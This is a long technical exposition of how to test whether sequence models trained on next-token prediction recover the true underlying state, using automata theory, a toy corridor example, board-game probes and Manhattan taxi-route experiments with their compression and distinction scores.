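# Accurate next-token prediction without coherent recovery of the underlying state

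## What it means for two histories to lead to the same state

Next-token prediction means training a model to give probabilities for the next symbol in a sequence from the symbols before it. Large language models learn from text this way, with words and pieces of words as the symbols, or tokens. Researchers also train smaller models on sequences whose source they know completely, such as the moves of a board game or the turns of a taxi ride, so that they can check every prediction against the rules. The moves so far put the game or the taxi in a definite situation, called the state, which determines which moves may come next.

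The model is given only the moves, never the state. Even if its predicted moves are almost always legal, training may not have produced an internal equivalent of the board or the street map. The model can still treat two histories that end in the same situation as different, or two different situations as the same. A small example, written out in full, shows how this can happen.

### A corridor of four positions

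A walker moves along a row of four positions, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, with a wall at each end. It starts at position 1 and can step left (L) or right (R), except that L is illegal at position 1 and R is illegal at position 4. A history (or prefix) is the string of moves so far, and a continuation (or suffix) is a string of moves that could come next. A continuation is legal if the walker can make every move in it without hitting a wall.

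| Position | Some histories that end there | Legal next moves | Legal continuations of two moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (no moves yet), RL | R | RL, RR |
| 2 | R, RRL | L, R | LR, RL, RR |
| 3 | RR, RRRL | L, R | LL, LR, RL |
| 4 | RRR, RRLRR | L | LL, LR |

Positions 2 and 3 allow the same next moves, so looking only one move ahead can't distinguish them. Looking two moves ahead can, because RR takes the walker from 2 to 4, but from 3 the second R hits the wall. LL likewise works from 3 but hits the wall from 2.

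The same difficulty arises in training. Suppose the data are random walks in which the walker picks evenly among the legal moves. The best possible prediction is half L and half R after both the history R and the history RR, so the predictions at those two points don't reward a model for keeping the histories separate. Any penalty for merging them comes later, when a walk reaches an end.

The corridor is a deterministic finite automaton, which has five parts: a finite set Q of states, a finite alphabet Σ, a transition rule δ that fixes the next state from the current state and the next symbol, a start state q₀, and a set F of accepting states. The automaton accepts a string if reading it from q₀ ends in a state in F. For the corridor, Σ is {L, R}, q₀ is position 1, and F contains all four positions. Q contains those four positions and a reject state, which the automaton enters when a walk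 hits a wall and never leaves. Rabin and Scott (1959), in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, pictured such a machine as a black box that reads a tape symbol by symbol and lights a "yes" or a "no" at the end. They ignored the wiring and used only the fact that the number of internal states is finite.

### The Myhill–Nerode theorem

The position numbers are a convenience. Somebody who had only the full list of legal walks could work out the states without them.

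Take any set K of strings over a finite alphabet Σ. For the corridor, K is the set of all legal histories. Two strings x and y are equivalent if, for every string z over Σ,

xz is in K if and only if yz is in K.

Two histories lead to the same state when exactly the same continuations are legal after both. This is the Myhill–Nerode relation, and it sorts all strings into classes. *Notes on State Minimization* (Trevisan and Williams, 2017) gives a form of the Myhill–Nerode theorem in which no finite automaton accepts exactly the strings in K if there are infinitely many classes. If there are finitely many, the smallest automaton that accepts exactly K has one state for each class.

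A correct automaton can't have fewer states than there are classes, because histories from different classes need different states. Suppose an automaton ends in the same state after x and after y. It then goes through the same states on any continuation z, so it accepts both xz and yz or rejects both. But if x and y are in different classes, some z is legal after one and illegal after the other, and the automaton is wrong about either xz or yz.

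An automaton with one state for each class reaches this minimum. It starts in the class of the empty string, moves from the class of x to the class of xa when it reads the symbol a, and accepts in the classes whose members belong to K. The next state doesn't depend on which member of the class we pick, because if x and y have the same legal continuations, they have the same ones beginning with a, so xa and ya are equivalent too.

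For the corridor this gives five classes, one for each position and one for all the strings that hit a wall. If the corridor had no right-hand end, there would be infinitely many classes. After n moves to the right the walker can make at most n moves to the left, so each n corresponds to a separate state.

Trevisan and Williams also describe a procedure that sorts an automaton's states into classes by checking longer and longer continuations. In the corridor, continuations of length 0 separate the reject state from the rest, continuations of length 1 single out positions 1 and 4, and continuations of length 2 separate 2 from 3. For an automaton with |Q| states, length |Q| − 1 is always enough, and some automata can need nearly that length. Long corridors also require long continuations. In a corridor with a hundred positions, positions 50 and 51 share every legal continuation of up to 49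 moves.

Rabin and Scott credit Myhill with a related theorem that compares strings by adding symbols on both sides, and complain that it can produce a very large number of classes. They trace the version above, which adds symbols only at the end and can need fewer classes, to Nerode's *Linear automaton transformations* (1958).

State in this sense depends only on which continuations are allowed. Two chess games can reach the same arrangement of pieces and still be in different states, because if a king moved and came back in one of them, castling may later be legal only in the other. State here does not depend on how likely each continuation is, whereas causal states are defined by grouping histories by the probabilities of all futures.

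### Conflation and fragmentation

A trained model has no list of states to inspect, so histories have to be compared by the continuations the model allows after each one. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counts a continuation as accepted if the model gives each of its symbols in turn a probability above a small acceptance threshold. The threshold is needed because trained networks give every symbol a nonzero probability. The model's grouping of histories can then be compared with the true grouping, and the two can disagree in two ways.

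Conflation is treating histories that lead to different states as if they led to the same one. For example, the history R ends at position 2 and the history RR ends at position 3. A model conflates these positions if it accepts the same continuations, including RR, after both histories.

Fragmentation is treating histories that lead to the same state as if they led to different ones. For example, R and RRL both end at position 2. If a model accepts RR after R but rejects it after RRL, it has fragmented position 2. This could happen if walkers in the training data seldom reversed direction twice and the model learned to treat a second reversal as impossible.

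The same model can do both, so Vafa and colleagues use a compression test on pairs of histories that share a state and a distinction test on pairs that don't.

Both errors also show up in one-step predictions after certain histories. A model that accepts RR after the history RR must give R some real probability after RRR, even though the walker is then against the wall. Vafa and colleagues prove more generally that a model accepts exactly the legal continuations after every history if and only if it allows exactly the legal next symbols after every history. Perfect one-step predictions would therefore rule out both errors, but they would have to cover every history and every legal symbol, and the measure researchers used first requires much less.

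### The share of predicted moves that are legal

Toshniwal and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, on chess games written as bare move lists. Each move was a starting square followed by a destination, such as e2e4. This notation lets researchers test how well a model tracks the board without inspecting its internals. If a history ends after a starting square, the legal destinations depend on which piece stands there and what is in its way. With enough training games, the models predicted legal moves with high accuracy, and the researchers took this as a sign that the models track the pieces.

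Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, applied the idea to Othello, a simpler game in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip their opponent's. Their model's only input was the names of the squares played. They measured the legal-move rate, the share of histories after which the model's top prediction is a legal move. The top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time after training on 20 million random games, 5.17 per cent after training on a much smaller set of championship games, and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. Memorising whole games can't explain the low error after training on random games, because the error on the test games rose only to 0.02 per cent when the training data excluded all games that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible.

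A high legal-move rate is good evidence that a model has learned something about the rules, but poor evidence that it has learned the states. For example, a rule for the corridor could always predict the opposite of the last move (and R at the start). A walker can always step back, so this prediction is legal after every history, in a corridor of any length. The rule has a legal-move rate of 100 per cent but uses only the last symbol. A model that gave 51 per cent probability to the reversal and 49 per cent to the other move would have the same rate, even though it would accept every continuation after every history. In a long corridor, where few walks touch a wall, it would also incur almost no extra training loss.

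In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained five kinds of network on a line of five positions much like this one, with a third symbol for standing still. The top predictions of all five were legal 100 per cent of the time, but a rule that always predicted standing still would also score 100 per cent.

One problem with the rate is that it is based on a single guess and ignores the other moves the model allows or rules out. Averaging is another. Vafa and colleagues (2024) describe a variant of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A model that picks a column at random, with no information about the grid, is wrong only when it picks a full column. With 1,000 rows, its prediction is valid in more than 99 per cent of states. The result also depends on whose histories are averaged. In *Verification of the Implicit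 World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) let an opponent choose legal chess moves to provoke mistakes, and none of their 24 models played legally throughout.

### A probe for the current state

Li and colleagues used probes to study what their Othello model computes on the way to its predictions. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some fact, such as the current board position, from a model's internal activations (the numbers its layers pass along). The model itself stays fixed during this training. If the probe succeeds on games it has not seen, the activations carry the information.

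Here the probes predicted whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which take weighted sums of the activations, had error rates that never fell below 20 per cent. With a small two-layer network as the probe, the error fell to 1.7 per cent at the best layer on the model trained on random games, and to 9.4 per cent on the championship model. The same probe on an untrained network was wrong about a quarter of the time. The linear probes' failure depended on the labels. Vafa and colleagues recount in their 2025 paper that later work got different results by labelling the discs according to whose turn it was.

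A successful probe reveals more about a network when the fact it recovers is hard to compute from the input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that finding a state in the activations is weak evidence of what the network has learned if an equally simple function could compute that state from the data. This applies to the corridor, where the walker's position is 1 plus the number of Rs minus the number of Ls. That is a weighted sum of the input, so a linear probe could succeed on almost any network that only keeps a tally of its symbols. Othello is a better test case because flipped discs make the colours much harder to compute from the moves.

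*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internals, notes that activations can hold information that later computation never uses. Li and colleagues tested for this by altering the activations until the probe reported a board with one disc changed, and the model's predictions shifted towards the moves legal on the altered board. In chess, however, Balogh and Jelasity found that in most of their models the board that a probe reads out plays no causal role in choosing the next move.

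Even a probe that reads information the model uses cannot rule out fragmentation. It gives many different activation patterns the same label, and that label can be correct even when the patterns differ in other ways that affect the output. For example, a probe could correctly output "position 2" after both R and RRL, while the model accepts RR after one and rejects it after the other.

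## Two tests of whether a model groups histories by state

Vafa and colleagues' method uses a model's outputs rather than its activations. It compares the continuations the model accepts after two histories and checks the result against the true automaton. It can therefore detect fragmentation that a probe would miss. However, it requires a known automaton, so it suits games, maps and puzzles better than ordinary text.

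### What it means to recover an automaton

Take an automaton like the corridor's, in which every state except the reject state is accepting. For a state q, let Legal(q) be the set of all continuations, of one symbol or more, that are legal from q. For a history h, let Accepted(h) be the set of all continuations the model accepts after h, meaning those in which every symbol in turn clears the acceptance threshold. The model recovers the automaton if

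Accepted(h) = Legal(q), for every accepting state q and every history h that ends in q.

A model that meets this condition can't fragment a state, because all histories that end there have the same accepted set. It also can't conflate two states if the automaton is the smallest one for its language, because different states then have different legal sets.

The condition requires a model to be sound, meaning it produces only legal sequences, and complete, meaning it allows all of them. Balogh and Jelasity, citing a 1967 result of Gold's, point out that no method can guarantee to learn a model that is both from sample sequences alone, even when a finite automaton generates the samples. In the corridor, for example, every walk in the training data is legal, so the data contain no examples of forbidden moves, and a legal move that hasn't appeared yet looks the same as a forbidden one. Soundness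 alone is attainable in principle, but full recovery is better treated as an ideal, and the tests as ways to find where a model falls short of it.

Vafa and colleagues prove that recovery is equivalent to allowing exactly the legal next symbols after every history. Recovery implies this condition because single symbols are themselves continuations, so if the accepted and legal continuations are the same, the accepted and legal next symbols are too. For the other direction, assume that the model allows exactly the legal next symbols after every history, and take any continuation a₁a₂…aₖ of a history h. Nothing leaves the reject state, so the continuation is legal exactly when each symbol is legal in turn. By definition, the model accepts it exactly when it accepts each symbol in turn. As long as the symbols so far are legal, h followed by those symbols is itself a history, so the assumption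 covers the next symbol too. The model therefore accepts every legal continuation and rejects every illegal one at its first illegal symbol.

The argument applies the assumption at every step, each time to a longer history, so it holds only if the model is right after every history. One wrong symbol spoils every continuation that passes through it, so a model that is right after 99 per cent of histories is not guaranteed to recover 99 per cent of the automaton.

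### Where the acceptance threshold comes from

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explain why trained networks give every symbol some probability. If a model gave probability p to the symbol that came next, its training loss is −log p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. When a model can't rule out a symbol, giving it a little probability therefore lowers the expected loss. Hewitt and colleagues treat a model's prediction as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one. To recover the symbols that are possible, they suggest, among other rules, keeping only those with a probability above a small threshold ε. Vafa and colleagues use this rule, with ε = 0.01 in their main results.

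In the corridor, a wall blocks R at position 4, so only L is legal. Suppose a model's prediction there is a mixture of 99 per cent the true distribution and 1 per cent an even split between L and R. R then has a probability of 0.005, which is below the threshold, so the model counts as ruling out R. If the even split makes up 3 per cent of the mixture, R has a probability of 0.015, which is above the threshold, and the model counts as allowing R.

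The threshold can also reject legal symbols. At most 99 symbols can each have a probability above 0.01, so if several hundred legal symbols were equally likely, an accurate model would count as rejecting all of them. Hewitt and colleagues raise this problem for English, where thousands of words can follow "The". The taxi data of Vafa and colleagues have only eight compass directions and an end-of-ride symbol, too few for this problem to arise. But if drivers take some legal turn less than 1% of the time, a model with exactly the right probabilities would still count as rejecting it.

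The acceptance rule thus does not distinguish "unlikely" from "illegal" below ε. Balogh and Jelasity call the threshold ad hoc and search for illegal predictions without one. The taxi models' scores change with ε.

### Why nearly correct is not nearly recovered

In the column-filling variant of Connect-4, a model can predict single moves accurately and still be far from recovering the state. The board has seven columns and n rows. A move is illegal only if the column is full, so the state is just the number of discs in each column.

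Each column holds between 0 and n discs, which gives (n + 1)⁷ states. No column is full in n⁷ of them. The share of states with no full column is therefore

(n / (n + 1))⁷,

or about 99.3 per cent for n = 1,000. In all of these states, a model that gives each column a probability of 1/7 after every history picks a legal column. It usually does so in the other states as well. Any given column is full in one state out of every n + 1, so over all states a random pick is legal with probability n / (n + 1), which is 99.9 per cent.

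On a standard Connect-4 board, which has six rows, the same two figures are 34 per cent and 86 per cent. The model captures equally little about the state in both games, and its score is higher on the taller grid only because a smaller share of that grid's states have a full column.

The model treats all states alike, however tall the grid is. It accepts every continuation after every history, even one that puts 1,001 discs in one column. A test may need a very long continuation to expose this. On a grid with 1,000 rows, for example, every continuation of up to 999 moves is legal whether the grid starts empty or with a single disc in the first column. The two cases differ only when the continuation drops a thousandth disc into the first column, which fits if the grid started empty but not if it started with a disc there.

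### The interior and the boundary

Some continuations carry no information about which of two states a history has reached, and Vafa and colleagues separate these from the ones that do. The interior of two states q₁ and q₂ is the set of continuations that are legal from both:

Interior(q₁, q₂) = Legal(q₁) ∩ Legal(q₂).

The boundary from q₁ to q₂ contains the continuations that are legal from q₁ and illegal from q₂, and that stop as soon as this happens:

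Boundary(q₁, q₂) = all continuations a₁…aₖ in Legal(q₁) but not in Legal(q₂), for which every shorter beginning a₁…aⱼ is in Interior(q₁, q₂).

The interior can be enormous. For one pair of grids in the column game, Vafa and colleagues count about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves that are legal on both, although 4 moves are enough to tell the grids apart.

Two walkers who start at positions 2 and 3 in the corridor and make the same moves stay one step apart until one of them hits a wall. A continuation is on the boundary from 2 to 3 if its last move takes the right-hand walker into the right-hand wall and neither walker has hit a wall before then. The only such continuations up to length 4 are RR, LRRR and RLRR. The continuation RRL is also legal from 2 and illegal from 3, but it isn't on the boundary because its first two moves already distinguish the positions.

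The boundary also contains four continuations of length 6 and eight of length 8. The number keeps doubling, so the boundary is infinite and any calculation has to stop at some length.

The order of the two states matters. The boundary from 3 to 2 is the mirror image of the boundary from 2 to 3 and begins with LL. In the column game, one of the two boundaries can be empty, because any sequence of moves that fits on a grid with one disc also fits on an empty grid. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees only that two different states have a non-empty boundary in at least one direction.

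The model's boundary between two histories h₁ and h₂, written ModelBoundary(h₁, h₂), has the same definition as the true boundary, but with Accepted(h₁) and Accepted(h₂) in place of Legal(q₁) and Legal(q₂). It contains the shortest continuations that the model accepts after h₁ and rejects after h₂. If h₁ ends in q₁ and h₂ ends in q₂, two fractions measure how well the model's boundary matches the true one. In both, vertical bars denote the number of members in a set, and the backslash means "but not in".

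Boundary recall = |Boundary(q₁, q₂) ∩ (Accepted(h₁) \ Accepted(h₂))| / |Boundary(q₁, q₂)|

Boundary precision = |ModelBoundary(h₁, h₂) ∩ (Legal(q₁) \ Legal(q₂))| / |ModelBoundary(h₁, h₂)|

Recall is the share of the truly separating continuations that also separate the two histories for the model. Precision is the share of the continuations separating the histories for the model that also truly separate the states. Neither fraction depends on the size of the interior. The uniform guesser in the column game separates no histories, so its recall is 0 wherever there is a boundary, whether the grid has six rows or a thousand.

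### The compression test and the distinction test

The distinction test, which exposes conflation, reports both recall and precision, averaged over many pairs of states.

The compression test exposes fragmentation by comparing two histories that lead to the same state. It uses only precision, because there is no true boundary between a state and itself and recall is therefore undefined. No continuation can be both legal and illegal from the same state, so the numerator of precision is always zero. If the model separates the two histories by even one continuation, precision is 0 and the pair fails. If it separates them by none, precision is 0/0, which Vafa and colleagues count as 1, and the pair passes.

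To try the tests on the corridor, suppose a model accepts both moves at positions 2 and 3 and treats all histories that end at either position alike. After the history R it accepts RR, because the first of these moves leads to position 3, where it also accepts R. It treats the history RR the same way as R, so it must also accept RR after RR, although the second of those moves goes through the right-hand wall. By the mirror-image argument, it also accepts a move through the left-hand wall. Repeating the argument shows that it accepts every continuation from positions 2 and 3.

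This model accepts RR, LRRR and RLRR both after histories that end at 2 and after histories that end at 3. None of the three sequences distinguishes the two positions, so the model's recall is 0 out of 3. It scores perfectly on the compression test because it accepts the same set of sequences after every history that ends at 2, so its boundary between any two of those histories is correctly empty.

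An example of fragmentation is a model that wrongly rejects the walk RRLRR and every longer walk that begins with it, but is right about all other walks. RRLRR is legal and ends at position 4. The histories RLR and RRL both end at position 2, but the model accepts RR after RLR and rejects it after RRL, so its boundary from RLR to RRL contains the single continuation RR. The precision is 0 out of 1, because the same continuations are legal after both histories.

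| Test | First history | Second history | Model that conflates 2 and 3 | Model that fragments 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | RLR (ends at 2) | RRL (ends at 2) | precision 1 | precision 0 |
| Compression | RRL (ends at 2) | RLR (ends at 2) | precision 1 | precision 1 |
| Distinction, up to length 4 | RLR (ends at 2) | RRRL (ends at 3) | recall 0 | recall 1 |
| Distinction, up to length 4 | RRL (ends at 2) | RRRL (ends at 3) | recall 0 | recall 2/3 |

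The order of the histories matters for compression too. After RLR, the fragmenting model accepts every continuation that it accepts after RRL, so a comparison that starts from RRL shows no error. The faulty rejection also hurts the model's result on the distinction test. RR should separate positions 2 and 3, but the model rejects it after RRL, so only LRRR and RLRR still separate them.

A model can get a high compression score without tracking the state at all. The uniform guesser in the column game accepts the same continuations after every history, so it would score 1 on compression for every state. The compression test only compares the continuations a model accepts after one history with those it accepts after another. A model with a false street map would therefore pass if it used the same false map after both histories, and the distinction test would be needed to show that the map was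 wrong.

### How the tests sample continuations

The number of continuations a network accepts grows exponentially with length, so nobody can list them all. For the compression test, a single continuation in the model's boundary is enough to show that the model treats two histories differently. Vafa and colleagues look for one by sampling. In their taxi data, each sequence begins with an origin and a destination, and a state consists of the current intersection and the destination. The procedure for each pair of histories is as follows.

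1. Draw a state at random.
2. Draw a length, then take two random walks of that many steps backwards along the streets from the current intersection. Read forwards, they give two different histories of equal length that end in the same state. Keep only histories that the model itself accepts and that leave the taxi able to reach its destination in fewer than 100 moves, the limit in the training data.
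3. Let the model generate 30 complete continuations after the first history, using only tokens with a probability above ε.
4. Give the model the second history, followed by each of the 30 continuations in turn, and look up the probability of every token.
5. If any token in any continuation fails to clear ε, the pair scores 0. Otherwise it scores 1.

The score for a state is the average over its pairs of histories, and the final score is the average over states. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas reran the test on one of the taxi models in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026). They report that the token that ends the ride must have a probability above ε, like any other token, and that a continuation that doesn't produce this token stops when the whole sequence reaches 128 tokens.

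For Othello, Vafa and colleagues can't so easily work backwards from a board to the moves that produced it. They simulate 1,000 random games, pick a board that at least two of the games reached, and use the openings that led to it in two of those games as the histories.

Sampling can only miss mismatches, so the measured score is an upper bound on the true score. The test would almost certainly catch the fragmenting model in the corridor if the first history were RLR, because about a quarter of random continuations begin with RR. About 97 per cent of the time, however, 30 samples would miss a fault that affects only one continuation in a thousand. More samples should therefore lower the score. For one taxi model, it fell from 0.14 with 10 samples to 0.10 with 30, although the drop is only about one standard error.

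For the distinction test, Vafa and colleagues have to estimate both the true boundary and the model's. On the street map, they find the true boundary by checking continuations of up to five moves, and report that longer limits give similar results. Recall is the share of continuations in the true boundary that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. For precision, they again sample 30 continuations from the model after the first history. Whenever the model rejects one of them after the second history, they cut it off at the first rejected token and check whether the shortened continuation really separates the two states.

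Five moves are enough to distinguish states in the four-position corridor, but far too few in a column game with a thousand rows. On the street map, the limit affects what recall can measure. The map has 4,580 intersections, so two states drawn at random almost never share one, and nearly every pair tests whether the model can tell two places apart. Most such pairs are probably easy, because the places are far apart and have different streets around them. Recall gives very little evidence about whether the model distinguishes two destinations. If two states differ only in destination, their legal moves first differ when the taxi reaches one of the destinations and may end the ride, which is usually much more than five moves away.

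### How strict the compression test is

One mismatch fails a pair, and each pair gives the model many chances to produce one. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that every token in the sampled continuations had the same probability d of failing the check after the second history, independently of all the others. With 30 continuations of 80 tokens there are 2,400 tokens, and the pair passes with probability

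(1 − d)²⁴⁰⁰.

| Mismatch rate per token, d | Probability that a pair passes |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.79 |
| 0.0003 | 0.49 |
| 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.00000000003 |

A score of 0.5 corresponds to a d of about 0.0003, so a model could fail half its pairs even if only about one token in 3,500 is mismatched.

A mismatch can also be small. If the model gives some legal turn a probability of 1.1 per cent after the first history and 0.9 per cent after the second, it accepts the turn after the first and rejects it after the second. The model would produce such a turn only about once in 90 opportunities, but 2,400 tokens could offer many of them.

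The same arithmetic means that compression and distinction scores can't be compared directly. To separate two states by a five-move continuation, a model has to get at most ten token decisions right, five after each history. At an error rate of 0.0003, it would succeed about 99.7 per cent of the time. That error rate would give a recall close to 1 and a compression score close to one half, so a model with those two scores isn't necessarily much worse at treating equivalent histories alike than at telling states apart.

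Real mismatches are not independent. The 30 continuations all start from the same place, where a taxi has only a few legal turns, so the procedure checks the same early moves repeatedly. A model that is wrong about the taxi's location is also likely to make several errors in a row, and only the first affects the score. Some pairs are also harder than others.

Beckmann and colleagues measured this last effect. They kept 60 pairs of 12-move routes fixed, with both routes in each pair ending at the same intersection, and changed only the destination.

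| Distance to the destination (moves) | Median length of continuations (moves) | Illegal moves per thousand | Compression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.983 |
| 31–45 | 83 | 1.18 | 0.700 |
| 46–60 | 86 | 4.45 | 0.400 |
| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | 0.167 |

Longer continuations can explain some of the fall between the first row and the second, but not the drop from 0.700 to 0.167 across the last three rows, where the lengths are almost the same. If d had a single value, those three scores would be nearly equal.

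If the illegal moves in the last row were spread evenly, at 9.18 per thousand, about half of all 85-move continuations would contain at least one, and a set of 30 continuations would almost never be free of them. Yet one pair in six passed. A pair passes only if its continuations contain no illegal moves or the model accepts the same illegal moves after both histories. So the illegal moves must be concentrated in certain pairs, or the model must accept the same ones after both histories, or both.

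If mismatches were clustered, so that half of all pairs had none and the other half had them at 1 per cent of tokens, the compression score would still be 0.5. The average mismatch rate would be 0.5 per cent, about 17 times the rate in the independent case. A score of 0.5 could therefore reflect either rare slips in every state or serious confusion in half of them. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) object on similar grounds to the common argument that small independent errors must ruin any long output of a language model, though their paper combines existing results and reports no new measurements.

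### Measures that give partial credit

*Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) uses a measure for chess that gives partial credit when some continuations agree, instead of failing a pair on the first that doesn't. It compares the true state with a predicted one by taking all the action sequences of some length m that are legal from each. Precision is the share of sequences legal from the predicted state that are also legal from the true state, and recall is the share of sequences legal from the true state that are also legal from the predicted state. Suppose a model places the walker at position 3 in the corridor when it is really at position 2. Each position allows three continuations of two moves, and two of these are shared, so precision and recall are both 2/3. For four moves, each position allows eight continuations and four are shared, so both fall to 1/2.

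The paper acknowledges that the result depends on m. The interior also counts towards the result. On the grid with a thousand rows, an empty board and a board with one disc would agree completely for every m up to 999. Next-move accuracy has the same weakness at a shorter length, and Vafa and colleagues avoid it by counting only the boundary.

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) keeps the names "compression" and "distinction" but applies them to neuron activations in models that write out intermediate steps. Its compression score for two prompts that lead to the same state is the number of neurons active on both, divided by the number active on at least one. For prompts that lead to different states, the distinction score is one minus that fraction. These scores vary smoothly and need no sampled continuations, but they don't measure which moves the model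 allows. The model can allow a move after one prompt and reject it after another even when both prompts activate nearly the same neurons.

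## Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues designed the two tests for any domain that a deterministic finite automaton can describe, and first illustrated them with transformers that give taxi directions. Almost every turn these models proposed was legal, yet the paper describes them as "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". That conclusion started the dispute over what a failed test shows. The paper bases this conclusion on test scores, rides with forced detours and street maps reconstructed from the models' routes, but these don't all support it equally well.

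### The street graph and the training rides

Vafa and colleagues started from a public record of 15 million New York taxi rides between January and March 2014, which gives pickup and drop-off points but no routes. After they removed duplicates and rides outside Manhattan, about 3.4 million remained. They matched both ends of each ride to the nearest intersection on a graph with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links, each running from one intersection to the next. A two-way street has links in both directions. Each link is labeled with one of eight compass directions, and no intersection has two exits with the same label. The median intersection has two exits, and none has more than four.

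A state consists of the taxi's current intersection and its destination. With 4,580 intersections, there are 4,580², or about 21 million, such states, plus one for a finished ride. The destination restricts only where the ride may end. Any turn along a real street is legal, even one that takes the taxi further from its destination.

The taxi record has no routes, so the researchers generated them in three ways. The shortest-paths set has the shortest route for each recorded ride. For the noisy-shortest-paths set, they imitated traffic by adding a random amount to the length of every street, on average equal to the street's own length, and then found the shortest routes on the altered map. They repeated this with 50 different alterations. The random-walks set doesn't use the taxi record. Each walk starts at a random intersection, takes a random turn at every step and stops after a preset length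 of between 3 and 100. The intersection where it stops becomes the destination.

| Training set | Sequences | Tokens | Network analysed | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 120 million | 12 layers, 89.3 million parameters | until it began to overfit |
| Noisy shortest paths | 30.6 million | 1.7 billion | 48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters | 5 |
| Random walks | 90.6 million | 4.7 billion | 48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters | 1 |

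They trained both sizes of network on each set and analysed the one that predicted held-out rides better. No origin-destination pair appears in both the training and test data.

### The scores

When the models always took their most likely next symbol, 96 to 99 per cent of their routes between new pairs of origin and destination were valid. The shortest-paths model found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time. Its training set covers about 14 per cent of all possible pairs, so it can't have memorised these routes whole.

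| Model | Legal top predictions | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True street map | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

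The legal-move rates round to 100 per cent, though no model is perfect. They are more informative here than in the column-filling game. The average intersection has exits in 2.15 of the eight possible directions, so a direction picked at random would be legal only about 27 per cent of the time. A model that almost always picks a legal direction must be using a good deal of information about the taxi's location, and the linear probe's success also suggests this.

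One preprint version of the paper has higher compression scores of 0.19, 0.07 and 0.68, a difference well beyond the standard errors of 0.01 to 0.02. Later work supports the lower scores. Beckmann and colleagues reran the original test code on the released models and got 0.101, 0.054 and 0.524. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a new model on the shortest-paths data and measured a compression score of 0.108 and a recall of 0.210.

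The two models trained on shortest paths do badly on all the new tests. Their recall is only about a quarter or a fifth, which is the share of continuations truly separating two states that also separate them for the model. Some of this is due to the training data. Driving around three sides of a block is usually legal but hardly ever the shortest way, so a model that has learned its training data well gives such a route almost no probability, which the test counts as an error. An ideal predictor of the same rides would be penalized in the same way.

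Vafa and colleagues also found that the shortest-paths model's compression score worsens with the number of two-way streets at the current intersection. They don't explain why, but the model may have learned to rule out U-turns, since a shortest route never doubles back. The turn it rules out would depend on the direction the taxi came from, so it would rule out different turns for two routes that reach the same intersection from different directions. A taxi that arrives on a one-way street can't go back along it anyway.

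The random-walk model was trained on more varied routes than the noisy-shortest-paths model. A random walk can take any legal turn at any intersection, whatever the destination, and 90 million of them cover nearly every street from many approaches. The amount of training alone doesn't explain the random-walk model's advantage. The noisy-shortest-paths model has the same architecture and went through its data five times, processing about 8.4 billion tokens against the random-walk model's 4.7 billion.

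### What the random-walk model gets right

The random-walk model distinguishes almost any two randomly chosen states by the right continuations, with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 1.00. This mostly tests local geography, because two such states are nearly always at different intersections. The model accepts the short routes that exist around each intersection and rejects others. It has learned a lot for a network that has seen only compass directions and arbitrary symbols for the intersections.

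Yet the random-walk model fails the compression test on half of all pairs when the continuations run to the end of the ride. Vafa and colleagues also scored compression for shorter continuations, and the model scores 100 per cent when the test looks only one move ahead.

So directly after two histories that end in the same state, the model allows the same turns. If it had placed the taxi at two different intersections, we would expect the turns to differ, because different intersections often have different exits. The mismatches come later, and rare errors over dozens of moves are enough to make half the pairs fail.

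The choice of destinations makes the test harder still. A random walk tends to end fairly close to its start. Beckmann and colleagues found that the median training ride starts only 9 moves from its destination by the most direct route. The compression test draws destinations at random from the whole of Manhattan, so it often involves trips of a kind that is rare in the training data. A low score could come from errors about the streets or from losing the taxi's position on an unusually long trip, and the test does not distinguish between these causes.

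### How much depends on the acceptance rule

All these scores use an acceptance threshold ε of 0.01. Vafa and colleagues repeated the tests with other thresholds and with two other rules for deciding which symbols a model allows. Top-p acceptance adds symbols from most to least likely until their combined probability passes p. Top-k acceptance takes the k most likely symbols. These tests used smaller samples than the main scores, with standard errors of up to 0.08, so the row for the 0.01 threshold doesn't exactly match the earlier table.

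| Rule for accepting a symbol | Random walks: compression | Random walks: recall | Shortest paths: compression | Shortest paths: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability above 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Probability above 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Probability above 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Probability above 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
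| Top-p, p = 0.99 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Top-p, p = 0.999 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Top-k, k = 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
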